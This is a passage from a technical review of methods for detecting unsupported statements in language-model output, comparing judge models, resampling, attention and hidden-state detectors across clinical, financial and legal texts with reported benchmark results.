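Even when there is a source, MedVAL doesn't flag every unsupported statement, because its prompt limits errors to those that matter clinically. In the toy example, "Metformin lowers blood sugar" is unsupported but could be level 1, while the wrong aspirin dose would be level 3 or 4. Leaving out the penicillin allergy could also be level 4, because MedVAL counts omissions as errors.

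In one test case, the X-ray findings included no sign of pneumonia and placed calcium deposits over the aortic arch. The generated impression suggested pneumonia and placed the deposits over the pulmonary artery. The physician graded the impression level 4. Untrained GPT-4o chose level 2, for which review is optional, while the trained version chose level 4 and found both errors.

Risk grades separate serious unsupported claims from minor ones, which helps a doctor who has time to check only a few drafts. But a claim's risk is harder to judge than whether the source record supports it. An invented appendectomy looks harmless in a cardiology summary, but it can lead a doctor to rule out appendicitis if the patient later arrives with abdominal pain.

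Language models agree little on severity without detailed guidance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of details from consultations. The models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.177). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.662, but this comparison used a different pair of models and more items, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

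In radiology, risk and support overlap considerably. On 190 radiology summaries, AlignScore, which measures only support, correlated at 0.678 with the physicians' risk grades. The trained Qwen3-4B reached 0.833, but its training included this task.

A safer design would keep the two verdicts separate. The judge would first label the statement as supported, contradicted or not addressed, and then grade the possible harm. A doctor could then see that an appendectomy is missing from the chart even if the judge rates the statement as low risk. A single risk grade can hide the missing record if the judge wrongly rates the statement as harmless.

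### Removing facts from the conversation

Researchers can also create unsupported statements by changing the source. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, started with transcripts of doctor–patient conversations and the matching visit notes. A language model removed selected facts from the transcripts, such as every mention of knee pain, and medical scribes then checked and corrected the 570 edited transcripts. The notes stayed the same, so a detector can't identify the unsupported statements by their style.

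The Amazon team also collected notes from four language models and had clinical experts label the errors that arose naturally. They used both datasets to test whether a detector's score rose or fell with the number of unsupported facts:

| Detector | Correlation, removed facts | Correlation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FENICE, a claim-based entailment method | 0.45 | 0.10 |
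| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for a count | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing note facts with the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing two lists of facts | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Vector similarity (BioBERT) between two lists of facts | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Extracting facts from both texts before comparing them worked best on natural errors. Once the facts were extracted, comparing vectors worked as well as asking Claude for a verdict, so extraction seems to have mattered more than the method of comparison. BN and colleagues conclude that their detectors generalise well, but a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of errors. The error count included statements that the experts had labelled as inferences, which a permissive judge would accept. A detector can also get the count right while flagging the wrong sentences.

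### Newer judges and missing facts

Fox and colleagues tested newer judges on pairs of visit notes, one clean and one with a single error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote across several runs changed how many notes the judges flagged, but didn't make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

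Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that checked each fact separately detected 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both methods failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, for instance when the doctor's conclusion cited an examination finding that had been removed from the examination section.

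## Signals taken from the generating model itself

To check every sentence of a radiology report against the X-ray, software would have to read the X-ray about as well as the system that wrote the report. Even when the source is text, having a large judge model read a long chart for every claim can be expensive. Some detectors therefore examine how the model produced the text instead of comparing the text with its source. Resampling methods generate the text several times and flag statements that the other versions don't repeat. Internal methods use the numbers computed inside the model as it writes.

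### Semantic entropy

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the man's daily aspirin dose?" five times from the toy chart, with some randomness in its choice of words. Three answers give 75 mg in different wording, one gives 300 mg and one gives 150 mg. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, measures how far such answers differ in meaning. An entailment classifier puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so these five form three clusters. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for K answers, with |Cₖ| of them in cluster k:

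pₖ = |Cₖ| / K

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The shares here are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with different meanings would score ln 5, or 1.61.

The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals, which is why Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, recommend it as a safety gate for clinical use. But it gives each question a single score, so the correct 75 mg and the wrong 300 mg both get 0.95. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses the score to drop whole questions. It takes 15 answers to each question about an image, calculates entropy with base-10 logarithms, and tries cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3. On that scale the aspirin question scores 0.41, so the 0.6 cut-off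 would keep it and the 0.3 cut-off would discard it, including the three correct answers.

Semantic entropy works poorly on longer texts. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on the same generated texts, with GPT-4o mini labelling each response. These are AUROC scores on RAGTruth, where the models answer from supplied documents:

| Detector | Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
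|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five extra samples | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Five extra samples | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the words written | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, trained on labels | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MIND | Hidden states, trained without labels | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

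Perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the model that generated it, beat semantic entropy on all four models and required no extra generation. Semantic entropy probably did worse because two long answers almost never entail each other in full, so nearly every sample forms its own cluster whether or not it contains an error. SelfCheckGPT instead tests whether the other samples support or contradict the response. On news summaries, none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 with any of the four models.

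*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims. It draws 25 samples, records whether each one entails, contradicts or doesn't address the claim, and computes the entropy of those labels. But if a summary invents an appendectomy and none of the 25 samples mentions one, all 25 get the same label, so the entropy is zero and the claim looks safe. Counting the samples that support the claim avoids this problem.

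### RadFlag

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses such a count to check chest X-ray reports. The report generator writes one report at a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and then ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 counts how many of those ten support each sentence of the first report. RadFlag flags any sentence whose count is below a cut-off.

The researchers chose the cut-off on 300 reports, aiming to keep wrongly flagged sentences to at most 5% of all sentences. They then tested two generators, MedVersa and RaDialog, on another 208 X-rays:

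| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a sentence if supported by | Fewer than 6 of 10 reports | Fewer than 4 of 10 reports |
| Unsupported sentences flagged | 147 of 522 | 153 of 644 |
| Supported sentences flagged | 54 of 906 | 61 of 711 |
| Precision | 73% | 71% |
| Recall | 28% | 24% |

RadFlag's flags were mostly correct, but it missed most of the unsupported sentences. Deleting every flagged sentence from MedVersa's reports would reduce the share of unsupported sentences only from 37% to 31%. RadFlag is more useful for identifying reports with many unsupported sentences. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flags averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences, compared with 1.9 for the other 151.

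RadFlag's design causes some of its misses. When GPT-4 compares the sampled reports, "mild" enlargement of the heart counts as support for "moderate" enlargement, because models often vary such details at high temperatures. But the same mismatch counts as an error when GPT-4 compares a sentence with the radiologist's report to make the answer key. RadFlag will therefore tend to miss errors of severity, size and position.

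RadFlag also did much better on some subjects than others. For MedVersa, it caught 38% of the errors about tubes and other devices but only 13% of those about the lining of the lungs. These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's breakdown are swapped. They appear to be swapped because the breakdown's totals match the overall results only if they are.

The reference labels are also imperfect. They are based on the radiologist's report rather than the image, so a real finding that the radiologist left out counts as a hallucination. GPT-4 assigned the labels, which matched those of clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. GPT-4 also counted the support, so it could make the same mistake in both tasks, which would inflate the results.

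### Errors that the model repeats

Resampling can only find errors that vary between samples. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls hallucinations "stubborn" when they have the same meaning in every sample, so semantic entropy scores them as perfectly safe. If a model misreads "aspirin 75 mg" as 300 mg every time, the entropy is zero.

In financial calculations, models often repeat the same wrong answer. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three models with eight or nine billion parameters on about 6,100 questions about excerpts from company filings. Each question required a calculation, such as a growth rate. The models answered each question once, then eight more times for comparison. When all eight repeats matched the first answer, that answer was still wrong 15 to 23% of the time, depending on the model. In many of these cases, the model had used the right figures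 in the wrong calculation.

How well resampling works depends on the model. Across all the answers, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose samples were unanimous on only about a third of the questions. The AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3-8B, whose samples were unanimous on more than 80%. Training a model to answer more consistently could make its errors harder to find by resampling.

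One possible remedy is to change the source between samples. *VIHD* (2026), which checks answers to questions about medical images, samples one set of answers with the full image and another with parts of it masked, then computes entropy from both sets. As in the earlier test with paired documents, an answer that stays the same when its evidence is removed probably wasn't based on that evidence.

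### Attention to the source

As a language model writes, its attention heads give each earlier token a weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the next one. The earlier tokens include both the source and the model's own text so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model hallucinates more when it attends less to the source and more to what it has just written. For each head they calculated a "lookback ratio":

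lookback ratio = A(source) / [A(source) + A(new)]

A(source) is the average attention weight per source token, and A(new) is the average per newly written token. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a chart of 100 tokens and 40% to 20 tokens of summary. The averages are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02) = 0.23. Its absolute value means little, because it is low even though most of the attention went to the chart. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and a simple classifier learns from labelled examples which of their ratios matter. *LEMON* (2026), a monitor for new language models, still describes these ratios as predictive of hallucination.

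A head can give the right line of the chart a high weight without the model using it correctly. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure use more directly, with one score for the source and another for knowledge stored in the model:

- The external context score takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most and averages their internal representations. It then measures how similar that average is to the representation of the token the model is producing.
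- The parametric knowledge score looks at the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store much of what they learned in training. It compares the model's predictions for the next word just before and just after each such layer. A large change suggests that the layer added stored knowledge.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated responses. ReDeEP combines the two scores to predict hallucination. Sun and colleagues also found that the heads often attended to the right information but the model lost it in later processing, so attention should not be treated as proof of support.

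Clinical results are similar. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used attention to link each sentence in summaries of doctor–patient dialogues and X-ray findings to the source sentences behind it. Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference labels. The links were good, with F1 scores of 88 to 97%, and would help a doctor find the relevant passage. But of the 2,477 correctly linked sentences written by HuatuoGPT, a medical model, only 63% were fully supported, compared with 42% of its incorrectly linked sentences.

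Yan and colleagues also scored each sentence by how strongly the model's attention for that sentence concentrated on one source sentence. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's output raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. For Qwen3-8B, a general model, the score was little better than chance (AUROC 0.59, compared with 0.77 for HuatuoGPT). The researchers attribute the difference to medical training, but HuatuoGPT is built on an earlier Qwen model, so the two models also differ in other ways. Yan and colleagues also chose the best way of combining the token scores separately for each model, which inflates both results.

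AgenticSum also scores attention to the patient's note, but Piya and Beheshti treat that score as a sign that the model relied on the note, not as proof that the note supports the sentence.

### Hidden states

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. A detector can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany errors. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained one for radiology reports generated by MedVersa. For each finding, a small neural network takes the hidden states of its words at layer 16 and returns a risk between 0 and 1. In one case, it gave a risk of 0.89 to a reported small collapsed lung that was absent from the radiologist's report.

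ReXTrust was trained on reports from 231 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.875 on reports from 58 others, against 0.800 for RadFlag. On findings needing medical action, it scored 0.896. GPT-4o supplied the labels for these tests, so these results share some of the uncertainty in RadFlag's. The two detectors seem to have different weaknesses. ReXTrust did well on fluid around the lungs (F1 0.84) and poorly on tubes (0.58), even though those figures cover only the findings on which it was most confident. But combining the detectors raised the AUROC only to 0.882.

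Wang trained a simpler detector, called a probe, on the hidden states of the three financial models. On answers that all eight samples confirmed, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.77, while the best signal from the models' outputs scored 0.55 to 0.63. An analyst with time to check a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers would catch 45% of the model's errors by following the probe's ranking, 37% by asking the model whether its own answers were true, and 20% by choosing at random.

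Two of Wang's controls weaken the case that the probe checks the answer. A probe trained on a network with random weights still scored about 0.63, presumably from surface features of the text. A probe that read the model's state before it had written anything scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the unanimous answers. There was no answer to check at that point, so much of the signal probably reflects how hard the question is. Such a signal can help decide what a person should review, but it can't show which figure in the answer is wrong.

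These detectors also generalise poorly to new material. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually ending up below that of the output signals. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that a spurious correlation in the data explained much of the leading internal detectors' performance on RAGTruth. A hospital would need fresh labels for each new model and probably for each new type of document.

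### Cost and accuracy against direct comparison

Three of these studies also ran a detector that looks at the source, on the same data:

| Generated text | Signal from the model | AUROC | Comparison with the source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, marked passages | Lookback ratios | 0.85 | Entailment classifier | 0.77 |
| News summaries, eight-token windows | Lookback ratios | 0.66 | Entailment classifier | 0.57 |
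| Clinical summaries by HuatuoGPT | Concentration of attention | 0.77 | Vector similarity | 0.76 |
| Clinical summaries by Qwen3-8B | Concentration of attention | 0.59 | Vector similarity | 0.70 |
| X-ray reports by MedVersa | Hidden states (ReXTrust) | 0.88 | Image-checking models | 0.66 |

The model's own signals outperform the alternatives in most of these comparisons, but the alternatives were weak. The image checker was a general system that Hardy and colleagues had adapted to radiology, and they acknowledge that a better adaptation might perform better. Vector similarity measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, so it can easily miss a changed dose. The entailment classifier had to judge fragments of eight tokens, which are often too short to make a statement. When Chuang and colleagues used the detectors to choose between candidate passages during summarisation, the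 classifier did as well as the lookback ratios, with 59.0% of summaries correct against 58.6%.

A strong language-model judge is a harder baseline to beat. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a carefully prompted judge often rivalled detectors trained on labels at detecting naturally occurring errors in answers based on documents. When the source is text, a judge is the better starting point because it needs no labels and can quote the line it relied on.

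Using internal signals takes very little computation once a detector has been trained. Wang's probe adds one short calculation per answer, whereas asking the model to assess itself means processing the whole prompt again. But a developer can read hidden states only in a model that runs on its own machines, which rules out most commercial chatbots. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) avoids this limit by having a separate open model read the finished text and recording that model's internal signals. It reports better results on RAGTruth than ReDeEP's AUC of about 0.73 to 0.75, so the useful signal may come from reading the text alongside its source rather than from having written it.

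Resampling works with any model but saves little when the source is text. RadFlag needs ten extra reports, and GPT-4 still has to compare every sentence with them. With a written source, GPT-4 could make the same number of comparisons against the source itself, without the ten extra reports.

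## Checking figures, technical terms and legal citations

Suppose a lease says, "The Tenant shall not assign this lease without the written consent of the Landlord." A summary that drops the word "not" keeps 13 of the 14 words but reverses the rule, and one that swaps "Tenant" and "Landlord" keeps all 14 but restricts the wrong party. In a company filing, changing "2025" to "2024" attaches a revenue figure to the wrong year.

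Text containing any of the three errors still scores high on measures of general similarity, just as wording scores failed to detect "left" in place of "right" in the Charité summaries. Comparing vectors instead of words helps little, because "Tenant" and "Landlord" have similar vectors as a result of appearing in the same kinds of sentence. Small changes like these also occur without being deliberately injected. For example, one answer in CanLegalRAGBench changed "shall not" to "may not".

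### Names and relations in a contract

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, check names and relations separately. Their system turns the source, the user's question and the generated answer into three graphs. One program tags the entities, such as parties, dates and amounts, and a small language model extracts the relations between them. The system then calculates two ratios:

entity grounding = entities in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all entities in the answer

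relation preservation = relations in the answer that match one in the source or question / all relations in the answer

Suppose the lease says, "The Tenant shall pay rent to the Landlord on the first business day of each month", and the answer swaps the two parties. The answer's four entities (landlord, tenant, rent and date) all appear in the lease, so entity grounding is 4/4, or 1. The answer has two relations, "Landlord pays rent to Tenant" and "rent is due on the first business day". The lease supports only the second, so relation preservation is 1/2.

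The combined score is a weighted average, typically with a weight of about 0.7 on entities:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

If the answer had named an outside company as the landlord, entity grounding would be 3/4 and the combined score 0.675. The weighting therefore treats swapping the parties as the milder error, although the swap would make the landlord pay the tenant's rent. A detector for contracts should flag any unsupported relation separately, whatever the combined score.

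The researchers tested the system on about 1,100 question-answer pairs based on 25 leases and 25 appeal court opinions. Each correct answer had a false counterpart with a substituted name or a logical contradiction. They also used control documents on other subjects. The scores are AUROCs:

| Text | HalluGraph | Entailment classifier | BERTScore (vector similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: coral biology | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
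| Control: economics | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Answers about contracts | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Answers about cases | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Vector similarity was close to chance on all four. On contracts, however, an ordinary entailment classifier did almost as well as HalluGraph. The legal average of 0.89 is also weak evidence of performance on natural errors. Noël and colleagues describe the legal answers as a generative task, but they injected the errors themselves, often by substituting names, which is what entity grounding detects. Entity grounding alone scored 0.87, while relation preservation, which should catch swapped parties, scored only 0.65 alone.

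The results also depend on the software that extracts the graphs. On contracts with convoluted clauses, the AUROC fell to 0.85 because the software missed some entities. On short general-knowledge texts, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, because more than 70% of them produced empty or nearly empty graphs.

The paper guarantees that an answer is grounded if its whole graph fits inside the graphs of the source and question. This guarantee covers the graph, not the sentence, so a false answer can get a perfect score if the extraction step drops a "not" or a condition. An answer can also repeat a false premise from the user's question and pass, because the question counts as a source.

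### Financial terms

A swapped financial term is harder to detect than a swapped name, because both the correct term and its replacement may appear in the source. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on such errors in Korean. GPT-4o wrote 202 conversations between a customer and an assistant, based mainly on documents from Korea's financial regulator. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then changed a few words in selected answers, and human annotators reviewed the results. The final test has 808 samples, half of which contain an error.

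The errors include four kinds of contradiction:

- a similar but different term, such as "credit loan" for "mortgage loan"
- a wrong number
- a changed or missing qualifier, such as "only" or "minimum"
- a conflict with an earlier answer in the conversation

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best detector overall, with an F1 of 0.860, followed by GPT-5 at 0.823 and Qwen3-32B at 0.732. Larger Qwen3 models missed fewer wrong numbers and changed qualifiers, but improved very little on altered terms, even at 32 billion parameters. Recognising that two numbers differ requires no knowledge of finance, but rejecting "credit loan" requires knowing that the two kinds of loan follow different rules.

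Cho and colleagues conclude that altered terms remain a bottleneck regardless of model size, but they break down the results by kind of contradiction only for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the errors that GPT-4o injected, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 90% of all contradictions, while Qwen3-32B caught 65%. The leading models may therefore have handled altered terms much better too.

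The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,624 examples, each with a short explanation of whether the documents contained the evidence. Its accuracy on samples with unsupported or irrelevant answers rose from 44.6% to 86.4%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5. The same procedure produced the training and test errors, so some of the gain may not carry over to natural errors, although the training and test documents came from different institutions.

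Some wrong answers in the test do not contradict the source. In one, the customer asks when the monitoring of preparations for new money market fund rules begins, and the answer gives the date the rules take effect. That date is in the documents, so a detector that compares only the answer with the source could miss the error. A detector for question answering needs the question as well. GPT-5 caught 82% of the off-target answers that GPT-4o had written but only 41% of Gemini's, which tended to use nearby information from the same document.

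Altered terms were uncommon among the errors of a working Korean financial chatbot, though they may be hard to detect. Of the 224 hallucinations that experts confirmed in its answers, 11 were misused terms, 22 were wrong numbers and 73 were invented details. Another 65 were responses to questions whose answers were not in the retrieved documents.

### Invented figures after financial training

Training a model on financial text can make it invent figures more often. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with two fine-tuned versions of it. One version was trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other on those examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. All three models summarised 240 texts, including 80 excerpts from real company filings.

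The researchers sorted invented content by how hard it is to detect. The last three columns show the percentage of summaries that their software flagged:

| Level | Example | Detection method | Original model | Writing only | Writing, concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for currency amounts | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| Covert, explicit | "1011 million" | Compare all large numbers with the source | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
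| Covert, implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | Compare the meaning with the source | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the most heavily trained version, but its tables consistently give 90.8%. The clearest evidence comes from the 120 texts that contained no amounts, where any currency amount in the summary had to be invented. The original model invented an amount in one summary, the version trained on writing in 96.7% of summaries, and the version that also learned calculations in 90.0%.

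Many of these amounts were stock phrases, such as "USD 1011 million", which appeared in half of the summaries by the version trained on calculations. One test used an excerpt from an Nvidia filing in which data-centre revenue rose 142%. The output of the version trained on writing included growth of 13%, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and a decline in operating income, none of which the excerpt supports.

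A strict metric that searches only for currency amounts would flag the USD 1.3 billion in that summary but miss the 13% growth and the decline in income. If a developer deleted the flagged amount, an investor would still read that growth was 13%. A strict metric can therefore understate how much of a summary is wrong.

Li and Liu go further and warn that such a metric could underestimate the true hallucination rate by an order of magnitude. Their results don't support this, because overt errors were by far the most common kind in both fine-tuned models. The search for other large numbers apparently found few summaries that the currency search had missed, since an amount such as "USD 3.3 billion" counts at both levels.

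The software also flagged faithful text. On the 40 filing excerpts with amounts, it marked 35% of the original model's summaries as overt hallucinations, although the model had copied the amounts correctly. It also flagged faithful phrases such as "remained stable" as implicit claims, which explains most of the original model's 17.9% implicit-claim rate. These rates are therefore unreliable for comparing the models.

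A detector has to check a number against the source together with what it measures, the period and the unit. If it only checked that the number appears somewhere in the source, it would accept "Revenue was $3 million" in the earlier example of a company with revenue of $40 million and a profit of $3 million. It should also treat "$1,200 million" and "$1.2 billion" as the same amount.

### Three checks on a legal citation

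A legal citation contains several claims in one line. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The claims are that the opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, that the passage relied on is on page 767, and that the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

Checking the citation takes three steps:

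1. **Does the authority exist?** The volume and page must lead to a real case, and the case must have the stated name. This is mostly a database search.
2. **Is the cited page right?** The checker needs a copy of the opinion with the printed page numbers.
3. **Does the passage support the proposition?** Any quotation must match word for word, and the passage must establish what the lawyer says it does. Apart from matching the quotation, this is a question of entailment.

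The checks matter because invented citations have become common. Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings that contain them. None of the three checks shows whether a later court has overturned the cited decision, and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, doesn't record that either.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, show why a citation that leads to a source still needs checking. Six systems answered 185 legal questions from retrieved passages and had to cite them. With a plain prompt, 57.3% of answers reached the right conclusion, but only 38.4% reached it and had citations that all led to a retrieved passage. The researchers' own system, GANDR, which uses a fixed answer structure, raised the second figure to 70.8%.

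In GANDR, a separate language-model judge also checks whether the cited passage supports each claim. One answer cites a clause on revenue sharing to support the claim that an agreement does not address ownership of intellectual property. The clause exists, but no single clause could show that the whole agreement leaves the subject out.

Two annotators with legal training judged 148 claims from GANDR's answers. The judge flagged under-supported claims with a precision of 80% and a recall of 88%, for an F1 of 0.84. It agreed only weakly with the annotators on whether a claim was supported, partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong passage. Qian and colleagues tested the system with supplied passages, so the results don't cover research in a full legal database.

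### PARCEL: one claim and the whole opinion

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in brackets, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) presents PARCEL, a benchmark built from such explanations. A language model wrote 849 supported claims about 85 recent decisions by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, and then produced altered versions, for a total of 3,396 claims. About half contradict the opinion, a quarter are supported and a quarter concern something the opinion doesn't address.

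To contradict an opinion, the model might change "affirmed" to "reversed" or attribute the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. To make claims the opinion didn't address, it added a precedent the court never cited, a plausible procedural detail, or an argument the court supposedly declined to consider.

Seven models received the full opinion and one claim at a time. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 0.97. Five models scored between 0.90 and 0.95, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash had also extracted the real explanations that were used as examples for writing the claims, which may have given it a small advantage.

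Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a lawyer has most to fear from an unsupported claim that passes. The researchers therefore also report a false entailment rate:

false entailment rate = P(model says "supported" | claim is contradicted or not addressed)

| Model | Contradicted (%) | Not addressed (%) | All unsupported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
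| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 48.8 | 19.2 |

All seven models passed a larger share of the claims that the opinion didn't address (15.4% overall) than of those it contradicted (4.3%). GLM-4.7 passed almost one in ten unaddressed claims but about one in 85 contradicted ones. As with patient records, one sentence can be enough to show that a claim is contradicted, but showing that it is unaddressed requires checking the whole document.

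Accuracy dropped most on plausible invented citations, to an average of 72%, compared with 80 to 81% on the other claims that the opinion didn't address. Much of that gap comes from Llama, which got only 24% of the invented citations right. The other six models averaged about 83% on invented citations and 84% on arguments the court had never discussed. "Invented" here means that the claim says the opinion discusses a certain case when it doesn't, though the case itself may be real. Searching the opinion for the case name would catch most of these errors without a language model.

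Some labels depend on how much inference a checker allows. One opinion says the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim being checked describes the crime as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured, which is what that section covers. Models frequently accepted the claim, but the benchmark labels it "not found" because the opinion doesn't use those words.

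Demir and Canbaz see this as legal knowledge overriding the text. A lawyer might see it as translation, like reading "hypertension" as high blood pressure. Only 27 of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by six or more models, so such disputes probably explain few of the errors.

### The right case but the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs. Some stayed as they were. In the others, the researcher changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models then read the paragraph and the cited text and decided whether the citation supported the proposition. If the citation gave a page, they received only that page. The table shows the share of altered citations that they caught:

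| Replacement | Court opinions (%) | Briefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100 | 93–100 |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93 | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61 | 52–83 |

The models with the best recall were not always the most useful. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions but flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 37% but flagged just 4%, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% and flagged 13%.

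In one example, a court had cited page 364 of a securities case about a Trump casino for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context, though it contains no such statement.

GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the page errors it missed. Asking a judge to quote its evidence is therefore a safeguard only if software confirms that the quotation is in the source. Software could also have caught many of the errors directly, because most of the altered citations accompanied a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

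Verma instead rewrote the prompt to make the models check quotations and look for support on the cited page. On court opinions, this raised recall for wrong pages by 10 to 28 percentage points, but all the models flagged more valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 36% of valid citations, up from 12%. GPT-4o mini reached the highest recall, 83%, but flagged 64% of valid citations.

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models flag more without making them more selective. That may be too harsh, because recall rose by more than the false-alarm rate for 13 of the 14 configurations, so balanced accuracy improved. But a model can sometimes achieve that just by lowering its threshold for flagging, so the figures don't show whether the models became more selective.

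Some of the altered citations may also have been acceptable. If a neighbouring page happened to support the proposition, a model that correctly accepted the citation received no credit. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

### Finding the cases first

Liu and colleagues set a task closer to checking an actual court filing. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts, of which 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeal courts before 2022. The researchers injected errors into half of those 1,000 excerpts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, and only 42 of them were correct.

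The checker receives an excerpt but none of the cited opinions. It has to identify the citations, look up the cases on CourtListener or the web, and mark every wrong passage. The researchers tested the systems on 390 excerpts. The best F1 was 68.8%, by Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5, in a search system built by the researchers, found more of the errors but raised many more false alarms:

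| Result | GPT-5 with search (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: case does not exist | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Recall: name and number belong to different cases | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Recall: misrepresented content | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Recall: wrong page | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Overall recall | 84.4 | 62.8 |
| Overall precision | 40.8 | 76.1 |
| Overall F1 | 55.0 | 68.8 |

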